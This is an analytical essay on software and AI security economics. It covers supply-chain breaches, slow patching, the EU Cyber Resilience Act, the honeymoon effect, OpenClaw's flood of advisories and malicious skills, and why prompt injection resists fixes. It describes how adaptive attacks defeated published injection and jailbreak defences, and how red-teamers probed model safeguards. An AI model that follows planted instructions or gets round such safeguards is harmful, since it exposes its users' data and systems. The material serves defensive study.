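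On the same assumptions, bringing the risk below 5% takes 22 layers, and 30 layers reduce it to about 0.02%. This still supports Lohn's main point that a modest number of extra layers can offset a huge increase in attackers. But each layer may slow people's work or add expense, as Lohn notes, and 22 layers with nothing in common would be hard to find.

Gaynor warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass. A figure such as 20% should come from red teaming, in which authorised testers act as attackers.

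### A poisoned extension at GitHub

On 18 May 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects for more than 150 million developers, discovered that an attacker had compromised an employee's computer through an extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says that the attacker copied internal repositories, which hold a project's code and its history. The attacker claimed to have about 3,800 of them, a figure GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its investigation.

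The extension was Nx Console, another team's popular tool. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) traces its compromise to an Nx developer whose system was hacked in an earlier attack on TanStack, another supplier of developer tools. The malicious version was in Microsoft's extension marketplace for only a short time, according to VPNCentral's *GitHub internal repositories breached after poisoned VS Code extension hit employee device* (2026).

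Getting a foothold this way is a weakest-link problem, because the attacker needs only one developer to install a poisoned extension. If a company has 1,000 developers, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of installing one in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. GitHub's staff could not have eliminated the risk by being careful, because the first weak links were on other people's computers. If two people had to approve each release of an extension, an attacker would have to compromise two accounts instead of one.

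Other defenses seem to have worked. GitHub had no evidence that the attacker reached its customers' own repositories, although some of GitHub's internal repositories contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. Detection limited the damage but came too late to stop the copying. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reported that a group called Team PCP was allegedly selling the copied repositories for $95,000.

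GitHub then had to deal with secrets that might give access to other systems. It replaced critical ones that Monday and Tuesday, starting with those that could do the most harm. On 26 May it announced that it was also replacing the signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines. Servers use the key to check that an update comes from GitHub, so a thief who had it could make a false update look genuine. GitHub described the change as a precaution and said all the programs it hosted were valid.

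Because one computer was compromised, administrators at many other organisations must now install the new public key on every such server. If an administrator misses the notice, the server will lack the key and reject future updates, including security patches.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for firms that run old software, understaff their security teams and patch slowly. Many of these firms increase their security spending only after an attack, much like the defender in Böhme and Moore's model. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end the shortage of skilled attackers that has protected such firms. They also expect it to disguise the habits by which investigators identify attackers, which would weaken the threat of arrest.

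A good example is Equifax, an American credit reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax circulated a warning and finished patching within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and stayed until 30 July, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had a security executive and regular audits, but it had not followed an audit's advice, given years earlier, to automate patching and keep an accurate inventory.

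Murphy and Stone give three reasons such firms should not wait for an attack. If many firms are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few specialists. Replacing old systems can take years, as it did at Equifax. And much of the harm falls on customers and the public, so firms have too little reason to prevent it.

The evidence that many organisations patch slowly is strong. In the British survey behind Murphy and Stone's patching figures, only 19% of businesses had given staff any security training in the past year. The forecast has less support, since the Equifax and WannaCry attacks both date from 2017. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which fits the forecast but does not show that trailing-edge firms suffered most.

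AI could help these firms too. A program that continuously lists every machine and its software might have found the server that Equifax forgot. Murphy and Stone accept this, but point out that every company's network is different, so someone has to adapt the tool to it, and these firms lack the staff to do that. They expect tools that review code to spread more easily, because companies use the same few programming languages.

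They recommend that firms do five things:

- Give one senior person the authority to order security changes.
- Check suppliers' security records before buying.
- Measure how long a critical patch takes to reach every affected machine.
- Use AI to review the firm's own code, starting with services open to the internet.
- Keep an automatic record of all machines and software.

Measuring the time until the last machine has the patch is especially useful, because an average would have made Equifax look good. Murphy and Stone suggest that governments let people sue over stolen data if a company fell below a legal minimum of care, which is essentially Varian's remedy for weakest-link problems. They concede that the rule may have little effect on small firms, which may not know about it or may have too little at stake in a lawsuit. For those firms they propose subsidised or free security audits,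 and public investment in defences that need little effort from each user.

Murphy and Stone note that cloud services fix flaws faster than firms that run their own copies of the software. For a firm with no security staff, moving to a well-run service may help more than any of the five reforms. But the firm would then depend on the vendor's security, and a single break-in there could expose every customer.

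## What happens when a new, little-tested product is released

Equifax lost its data through an old application that its staff had overlooked, whereas a new product is a concern because hardly anyone outside the company has tested it. For popular software released before 2008, the first flaw more often than not took longer to appear after release than the second took to appear after the first, even though the simplest flaws are still present in a product's first weeks. AI platforms may not have a similar delay before their first flaw appears.

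### Why makers ship early

Anderson's 2001 paper explains early release through the economics of software markets. A program is worth more to its users when many other people use it, because users can exchange files and other companies write add-ons. Customers who have built their work around one program also find it expensive to switch. The first company to reach the market can therefore win most of the customers and keep them, even if a rival later offers something safer. People called the resulting policy the Microsoft philosophy: "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Anderson thought this policy was perfectly rational in many such markets.

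The maker also bears only part of the harm a flaw causes. Suppose another month of testing would cost the maker $2 million in lost sales and prevent $10 million of harm, of which $1 million would fall on the maker. The extra month would leave the maker and its customers $8 million better off overall but the maker $1 million worse off, so the maker releases the product without the extra testing.

Anderson supports this with evidence from cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks there grew careless and faced epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

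Even a maker who wants to test for longer may be unable to charge for the extra testing. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Suppose that 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

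A company choosing between two AI agent platforms is in a similar position to a used-car buyer. It can easily compare features and prices, but it can't see how thoroughly each maker tested its code, so it has no reason to pay more for the better-tested one. The comparison is imperfect because a car's owner knows whether the car is bad, while a software maker knows how much testing it did but usually not how many flaws are left. Even an honest maker therefore can't tell a buyer much about the flaws that remain.

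The usual remedy is an independent evaluation, but Anderson found that it matters who pays for it. Under the Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under a later European scheme and its successor, the Common Criteria, the maker chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, so it has an incentive to pick the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and thought the Common Criteria approach had failed in all of them, though disputed cases are a biased sample.

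### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The European Union approved the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024 to make product security a legal duty. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately and some remote data processing, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission says the law also addresses buyers' difficulty in telling which products are secure (quoted in Tsai, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

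Only the reporting duties apply to makers so far. They took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A maker must now report two kinds of event: attacks that exploit a flaw in its product, and incidents that severely affect the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets these deadlines:

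- An early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event.
- A full notification within 72 hours.
- A final report within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, the limit is a month.

ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that organisations that support open-source projects have the same reporting duty only to the extent that they take part in development. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online platform for these reports. Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the platform was live by mid-September.

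CRA reports go to ENISA and to national response teams, which can delay sharing them with one another in exceptional circumstances. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) seems to be mistaken in describing the result as a public report. Buyers do not learn directly which products attackers have exploited, so the reporting duty does little about the used-car problem.

Europe's requirement that makers report flaws in their products does little to prevent early release. The duty to report a flaw begins only when the maker learns of reliable evidence that someone has maliciously exploited it, so a maker who sells a barely tested product in Europe today can comply by reporting the attacks promptly.

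Security becomes a condition of sale only in December 2027 (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Makers will then have duties covering planning, design, development and maintenance, and some products may need an outside assessment before sale. If the makers choose and pay the assessors, Anderson's objection will apply again.

The duty to maintain products may do more to change the incentive to ship early. A software developer quoted by Tsai complained that makers would owe users free security updates for at least five years. If so, each flaw left in a product could mean years of unpaid repair work. In the example above, this work would raise the maker's $1 million share of the harm, and if that share rose above $2 million, the extra month of testing would save the maker money.

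### The honeymoon effect

Users usually report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release and more slowly as the maker fixes the obvious ones. If security flaws followed the same pattern, a new product would be most dangerous on its first day. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 700 released versions of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and PHP. The researchers used public databases and more than 200,000 security bulletins to date flaws disclosed between January 1999 and January 2008, and kept only those for which someone had demonstrated a practical exploit.

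For each version, they measured the days from release to the first publicly reported flaw, which they called the honeymoon period. They then divided this by the days between the first report and the second:

honeymoon ratio = (release to first flaw) / (first flaw to second flaw)

A ratio above 1 means the first flaw took longer to appear than the second, the opposite of what happens with ordinary bugs. The ratio was above 1 for 431 of the 700 versions (62%). Honeymoons lasted from one day to more than three years.

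| | All versions | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median honeymoon | 110 days | 115 days | 98 days |
| Median ratio | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| First flaws that also affected an earlier version | 77% | 83% | 59% |

Clark and colleagues overstate their result when they write that new software "overwhelmingly" gets a honeymoon. If reports arrived at random at a constant rate, about 50% of versions would have a ratio above 1, and the median ratio would be 1. The real figures are higher, but in 2004 only 49% of versions had a honeymoon. Different versions of a product also share code, so one report can count as the first flaw in several of them, and the 700 versions amount to fewer than 700 independent tests. It is also odd that the median ratios for open-source and closed-source versions are both below the overall median, since these two groups make up nearly the whole sample.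 The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact ratio.

The evidence is still enough to reject the idea that software is generally most vulnerable when first released. People reported 28 flaws in Windows XP during its first year on sale and 119 flaws in XP about six years later, during the first year of its successor, Windows Vista.

Clark and colleagues prefer the explanation that people need time to learn how a program works before they can find flaws in it. Their main evidence is that 77% of first flaws also affected an earlier version. If those flaws had been easy to find, someone would presumably have found them sooner. Searchers also took longer to find first flaws that were new to a version, with a median honeymoon ratio almost twice as high as for inherited ones. Reusing old code therefore seems to shorten the honeymoon, because attackers have already studied that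 code.

Clark and colleagues measured neither familiarity nor code quality directly, so this does not prove the paper's claim that familiarity matters more. Some of the 77% reflects how much old code each version contained. In Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD data, old code's share of the reported flaws was only about the same as its share of the code. The longer honeymoon for new flaws is better evidence that familiarity matters, although old code may also differ from new code in other ways.

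Some products have no honeymoon because the maker ships a flaw already disclosed in an earlier version. Clark and colleagues put the share of such products at about 21%, and at 34% among closed-source products. When they included these cases, the median honeymoon fell to 83 days and the median ratio of the first interval to the second fell to 1.0. A maker can avoid this by checking each new release for known flaws from its older products.

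### A quiet start is weak evidence

If the first flaw often takes months to appear, a few months without a report are weak evidence that a product is secure. Suppose a buyer thinks that one in five new products has no serious flaw that anyone will find, and that for the rest, the first report arrives at random, with a median wait of 110 days. A flawed product then has a 57% chance of going its first 90 days without a report, so 90 days without one should raise the buyer's estimate that this product is sound only from 20% to 31%.

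A year without reported flaws would raise it to 71%, but only if people were examining the product as closely as they examined Windows and Firefox. If nobody is looking, even a long period without reports is almost no evidence of security. The study also covers only public reports, so if an attacker found a flaw in the first week and kept it secret, the study would still count the product as being in its honeymoon period.

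The study sampled new versions of established products. Nobody outside the company knows the code of most brand-new products, which should lengthen their honeymoon. But developers usually build these products from libraries that attackers have known for years, and a library flaw like the one in Log4j affects a product from the day it ships.

### OpenClaw: 68 quiet days, then 470 advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, edit files and control a web browser. According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as a weekend project called Clawdbot on 24 November 2025. It attracted only modest attention for two months.

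On 29 January 2026, the project took the name OpenClaw and opened a marketplace for add-ons called skills. It gained 60,000 stars on GitHub in four days (a star is a user's bookmark, so it shows interest more than use). By 3 March it had more stars than any other software project on the site. Li and colleagues note that OpenClaw had no security response team and did not require anyone to review new skills. Steinberger had not set out to win a market, so Anderson's economic argument cannot fully explain why untested software is released.

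Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 security advisories, which are notices that describe a flaw, between 31 January and 15 April. They came in three waves:

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 13 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5 |

The first wave was a coordinated audit. The second began while developers were still merging the fixes from the first.

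The first wave of advisories began 68 days after OpenClaw's launch but only two days after it took its new name and became famous. By Clark and colleagues' measure, this looks like a honeymoon, since there was a long wait for the first advisory and then several arrived each day. But the honeymoon seems to have depended on few people knowing about the product, because OpenClaw had almost no grace period once it was popular.

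Attackers also targeted OpenClaw, and some did not need a flaw in the program. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills in the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Later reports put the total at 1,184. One skill claimed to provide financial data and told users, through the agent, to first install a helper program, which was malware. OpenClaw gave the skill's text the same trust as its owner's instructions.

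### Where the flaws were

One might expect an AI agent's flaws to lie mainly in how its model can be fooled. Most of OpenClaw's were in the ordinary software around the model:

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks who is connecting and passes messages and commands between the other parts | 121 |
| Message channels | Connect OpenClaw to 15 messaging services | 119 |
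| Command filtering | Decides which commands may run on the user's computer | 77 |
| Tool handling | Carries out the model's requests to use a tool | 69 |
| Container | Is meant to isolate the agent's commands from the rest of the computer | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | Add functions that other people have written | 28 |
| What the model reads | Instructions, messages, files and results from tools | 11 |
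| Other parts | | 6 |

In a February snapshot, 13 of the 35 channel flaws came from the same mistake. An agent's owner can list the people whose messages it should obey. Several channels checked senders against this list by display name or username, which users can change, instead of by permanent account number, so a stranger could pose as someone on the list. Developers had written a separate identity check for each messaging service, and Suwansathit and colleagues think a single shared check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

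The code passed the project's tests. One test for the Telegram channel confirmed that OpenClaw accepted messages from people listed by username, but nobody had asked whether accepting them was safe. When the developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test, so it now checks that OpenClaw rejects such messages.

Many of the command filter's flaws also came from one mistake, which was relying on a command's text to determine what the command would do. The same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding forms that the filter misclassified. If developers block each form separately, forms that haven't been found yet still get through. Anderson's second escape, a single fix that removes many bugs, would apply if the developers changed how the filter identifies commands.

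The count of 11 for what the model reads probably understates the risk in that part. It includes some cases of prompt injection, but an advisory usually describes a specific defect that a developer can fix. Models' general tendency to follow planted instructions may not get an advisory at all.

### Three lesser flaws that gave full control

Suwansathit and colleagues also found three flaws in the gateway and in the program that runs commands on the user's computer. The flaws' advisories rated them only moderate or high, but together they let an outsider run commands on that computer without logging in, which is among the most serious things a flaw can allow. Each part had its own checks but accepted what the other parts sent it, so no check covered the full sequence of the attack.

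A team that fixes critical flaws first could easily leave such a combination open, because it might postpone all three of these flaws. Fixing any one of them would break this chain, but an attacker may be able to substitute another flaw for the fixed one. Nobody can check every combination by hand, since 470 flaws form about 17 million possible groups of three. Most of those groups are harmless, but a reviewer who looks at one flaw at a time will not see the dangerous ones.

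### What a count of advisories measures

OpenClaw's fame attracted researchers, so its 470 advisories do not show that it is less secure than an agent with ten. An obscure product with the same mistakes might have none because nobody has looked. Where people look also affects each component's total. In the February snapshot, the command filter had the most advisories, with 46 to the gateway's 40. By April, the gateway had 121 and the filter 77.

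The total varies by source. Li and colleagues report that public trackers listed just over 100 advisories and just over ten CVE entries by April. If those trackers were roughly complete, an operator whose scanner relied on the CVE catalogue would have learned of only a small fraction of the 470.

The 470 advisories show that OpenClaw already had a large number of flaws when it became popular. Many were simple enough that a shared identity check or a basic review before release would have caught them. An advisory for a flaw that the developers have fixed is still partly good news, because anyone who updates is protected from that flaw.

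### From disclosure to attack

The honeymoon runs from a product's release to the first report of a flaw. How soon attackers act after a flaw becomes public is a separate question, and a product can have a long honeymoon followed by an attack the next day. The cloud security company Sysdig measured the second interval for three AI and data tools in spring 2026, using decoy servers that it set up after each advisory appeared:

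| Product | GitHub stars | Advisory (UTC) | First observed attack (UTC) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | More than 145,000 | 17 March, 20:05 | 18 March, 16:04 | 19 h 59 min |
| Marimo | About 20,000 | 8 April, 21:50 | 9 April, 07:31 | 9 h 41 min |
| LMDeploy | 7,798 | 21 April, 15:04 | 22 April, 03:35 | 12 h 31 min |

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a flaw in Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, that let anyone run code on a server with a single web request. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the developers of Marimo, a notebook program in which data scientists write and run Python code, required a login for the other connections of the same type but not for the one that opened a command line. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes a flaw in LMDeploy, which runs AI models on a server. When a user supplied the web address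 of an image, the server fetched whatever was there, even if the address was inside the owner's private network.

In all three cases, Sysdig knew of no public exploit at the time of the first attack. The advisories named the faulty part and described the mistake, which was enough for attackers to write their own exploits. These flaws were much easier to exploit than the PHP flaws of October 2026, which most attackers could not exploit for days even though they had the patch to study.

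The LMDeploy figure depends on which advisory it is measured from. The project published one on its own page on 18 April, about 84 hours before the attack. Sysdig counts from when the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page, because outsiders cannot easily search individual projects' pages. An operator who followed the project closely had three and a half days to patch, while one who relied on the main page had half a day.

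All three figures record when an attack reached one company's decoys. Somebody may have attacked a real server earlier, and an attack on a decoy does not show that any real organisation lost data. There were also few attackers. In the Marimo case, only one internet address exploited the flaw, while 125 others scanned or probed the decoys. Sysdig also had more reason to write about fast attacks than about flaws that nobody attacked, so the three cases cannot show how soon attacks typically begin. The Marimo case has some outside support, since CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 23 April, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

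It is plausible that attackers used AI to turn the Marimo advisory into an exploit, as Sysdig suggests, but the observed attack is poor evidence for it. The intruder ran a short test script and then explored the decoy by hand, mistyping at least one command. The advisory identified the connection that lacked a login check, so a competent person could have written the exploit without AI.

The cases are better evidence that obscurity offers little protection once an advisory is out. Marimo has about a seventh of Langflow's stars, and attackers reached it in half the time. The Marimo flaw did not yet have a CVE number, so an operator who waited for a CVE entry would have heard about it too late. Both products can be valuable targets because people connect them to databases and cloud accounts and store the passwords and access keys on the same machine. Under the work-averse attacker model, the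 attacker had no reason to wait, because the exploit took little work and each machine could bring in a lot of money.

### Old mistakes in new software

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI models to connect to outside tools and data. It appeared in late 2024, so all the software that implements it is recent. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE catalogue for MCP flaws disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026 and found 119 records. Most were unrelated to AI, because "MCP" also stands for several other technologies. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, left 24 flaws.

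Of the 24 flaws, 87.5% were rated critical (14) or high (seven). He and colleagues suggest that MCP software often has access to files, databases and other services, so a simple mistake can do a lot of damage. But 24 is a small sample, and researchers may be more likely to request a CVE entry for a serious flaw than for a minor one. He and colleagues could find only the year for 14 of the flaws, so the dataset cannot show how long MCP products went before their first flaw.

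In 18 of the 24 cases, the software failed to check its input properly before using it. Typically, this meant that outside text could run as a command, or that a request for one folder could reach files in another. Attackers have used such flaws against websites for decades. Even Anthropic, which created MCP, had three critical flaws in its own MCP program for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code. An attacker could exploit many of the server flaws in the dataset without involving a language model.

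Clark and colleagues thought that knowing a program's code helps people find its flaws, but knowing common mistakes helps too. Someone who has spent years finding unchecked input in web applications can look for it in an MCP program on the first day. This helps explain why a new kind of product may not get a long honeymoon, even though its code is unfamiliar.

AI probably shortens the honeymoon further. If honeymoons exist because people need time to learn new code, a model that can read a whole program in minutes removes much of that delay. Even the small models in AISLE's test found many known flaws in code they were pointed to. OpenClaw alone can't show how large the effect is, because its sudden fame would have attracted researchers even without AI. A proper test would repeat the 2010 study on products released in 2025 and 2026, including those with no reported flaws.

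It seems reasonable to expect that an obscure AI platform may have months before its first reported flaw, while a popular one may have only days. A maker cannot rely on having months, because it does not control when its product becomes popular. OpenClaw went from modest attention to 60,000 new stars in four days, which was far too little time to test a program that can run commands on its users' computers.

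## How fixing a model differs from patching software

Most of OpenClaw's 470 advisories described ordinary software flaws, which developers could find in the code and correct. Prompt injection is harder to fix because no particular line of code is wrong. When an agent summarises an email, its model receives the maker's instructions and the email as one stream of text. If the email contains a planted instruction, the model may follow it, and no exact rule in the program determines whether it does. The maker can still make such attacks succeed less often.

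### Why database injection was easier to fix

Programmers had a similar problem with databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting the name a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor can type text that the database treats as part of the command, and so read or change other people's records. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as data, however the visitor words it.

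In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's NCSC in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as the same mistake as SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The recruiter can't keep the CV separate from the instructions, because inside the model there is "only ever ‘next token’" (a token is a word or part of one).

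Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to ignore instructions inside the label. This helps, but the model processes the label as more text, so the boundary depends on the model's training and the software does not enforce it. In an essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that each such proposed fix gives attackers a new way in.

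David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. The argument depends on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model with a separate channel for data. But the history of SQL injection is discouraging, because developers were slow to adopt even an exact fix. The attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, and became rare only after years of data leaks had pushed developers towards safer defaults.

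A language model does not keep data separate from control, which weakens Cohen's reply to the principle that a defender can defend only against known attacks. The principle therefore describes models better than it describes ordinary software.

### How to tell whether a flaw is gone

A single test can confirm that OpenClaw's Telegram channel now rejects senders listed only by username, and the developers can rerun it after every update. A model's resistance to planted instructions is harder to test, because an instruction can be worded in any number of ways and the model may respond differently to the same wording on different runs.

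Suppose a developer changes a model and then tries 200 independent prompt injections, all of which fail. If the true success rate were 1.5%, all 200 would still fail about one time in twenty. More attempts would narrow the range of plausible success rates, but only for the kinds of attack tested.

Changing a model can also affect behaviour that its maker did not mean to change. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5, when both ran without the company's usual instructions and extra safeguards. On the company's chat service, which adds such instructions, both scored about 99.5%. These tests covered harmful requests from users, not prompt injection, but they show that a newer model can be slightly worse in one respect and that a few paragraphs of instructions can make up the difference.

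Filters have a different drawback, which is that they also block legitimate input. An agent might read 10,000 emails, ten of which contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other emails would stop nine attacks and about 100 ordinary messages. Loosening the filter lets more ordinary mail through, but also more attacks. A length check in ordinary code rarely involves such a tradeoff, because text too long for the memory set aside for it is never legitimate.

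### Defences that only stop old attacks

Developers often train a model on past attacks, or build a filter from them, and then test this defence on a fixed set of similar attacks. A good score shows that the defence handles attacks like those in the set, but it is little evidence that the defence would stop an adaptive attack, which someone designs or adjusts after studying the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its maker's rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

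Against a defence that trained the model to resist planted instructions, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the fixed test and 96% in the adaptive one. Of four separate filters, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the best let through 71%. Keeping part of a defence secret did not help much either. Attacks on a defence with a hidden check succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

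Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past defences. Collectively, they succeeded in every scenario. In a subset that allowed a direct comparison, they succeeded in 100% of cases and an automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it does not show that a typical person does better than the program. Automated attackers have also probably improved since 2025.

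Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. They gave their attacks plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. The rates of 90% and above are therefore not forecasts for real products. The study does show convincingly that fixed tests can be badly misleading, since some defences did very well on them and very badly against these attacks.

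Newer models show a milder version of the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed disguises had almost stopped working, and that most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

A filter built from past attacks can still be useful. Mass attackers were slow to replace old software exploits, and if they are equally slow to replace old injection texts, such a filter will stop many of their attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters block some unsophisticated attacks. But rewording a paragraph takes much less work than writing a new software exploit, so mass attackers have less reason to keep using old injection texts.

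Training on attacks might also work better if developers generated new attacks throughout. Nasr and colleagues report that in earlier research on image recognition, only this kind of training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack included in it.

### Test results from 2026

AI companies now publish some prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan ran with AISI. Digital Applied (2026) summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covered GPT-5.6.

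| Model | Test | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Writing code | 200 | Not specified | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Not specified | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | Not specified | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | Not specified | 0.1% |
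| Mythos Preview | The same | 100 | Not specified | Near zero |
| Opus 4.8 | Writing code | 200 per scenario | Yes | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 (June) | Writing code | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Automated attacks typed directly into a chat | Not specified | Not specified | About 0.05% |

The same model can be safe in one job and easy to attack in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code, but it failed in most scenarios when it controlled a screen and the attacker had 200 attempts. TechRepublic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through messages typed into a chat. The chat figure is therefore less useful for judging an agent that reads strangers' emails.

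Results from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 looks worse than the older Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks on coding tasks, with an attack success rate of 2.09% compared with 0%. The most likely reason is that the later test was harder, although the model could also have become weaker. Comparing models within one test is safer, and in such a comparison the attack success rate for Fable 5 was about a fifth of the rate for Opus 4.8.

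Progress over the year seems to have been fast. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

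### What 500 attempts do to a low success rate

Even a 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can usually try again. The formula for a system with many components also applies to repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 69 attempts and about 99% after 500 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
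|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

So a tenfold reduction in the success rate matters a great deal, even though it does not remove the flaw.

A published attack success rate needs to state whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. If attacks succeed in 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the model is very hard to attack. If 0.41% of single attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

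Real attempts are not fully independent, though. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives an attacker targeting Opus 4.6's screen control a 99% chance of success after 24 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200. Perhaps attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios, while in about a fifth of them everything this attacker tried failed. The formula therefore overstates the gain from repeating similar attempts. It may understate the gain for an attacker who learns from each failure, because the success rate then rises with each attempt.

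Other areas of security can accept a low success rate for attackers. A thief has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try, and a bank that keeps the card after three wrong guesses limits the thief's total chance to 0.03%. This works because the bank can recognise and count every guess. Prompt injection attempts are harder to count because they can come from different senders and look like ordinary text.

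Attackers who target many agents at once do not need to try any of them twice. If someone sends one message to 100,000 agents and it works on 0.1% of them, 100 agents follow the attacker's instruction.

### Advantages of a hosted model

Most people use the leading models through the provider's servers, so the provider can change a model or its filters for every user at once. Nobody has to find a forgotten, unpatched copy, which Equifax failed to do.

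When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier, a program that decides whether to block a request. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier stopped the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". Users of the hosted model had nothing to install. But even for a jailbreak that Anthropic knew about and could study, the reported result was a success rate rather than a complete fix. If one attempt in 200 still worked and nobody limited the attempts, a persistent user would probably get through.

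A provider can limit attackers' attempts, and it has more information for doing so than any one customer because it may see the same strange email reach agents at a thousand companies. David C expects attackers to need practice to refine an attack, which would leave traces such as failed requests to use a tool. OpenAI says it detects and disrupts misuse by combining model refusals and automatic classifiers with later analysis. That system targets users who try to use the model for hacking, but a provider could look for planted instructions in a similar way.

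An attacker can avoid some of this scrutiny by practising on a different model or a private copy of the agent. The provider may also notice a successful attack only after the attacker has taken the data.

Some human testing suggests that the safeguards around current models hold up better than the defences in the 2025 study, which people got past in every scenario. Testers at Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for published flaws. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although in four sessions they produced one with the help of a weaker model. This was a test against jailbreaks, and a determined group could spend much longer than 74 hours.

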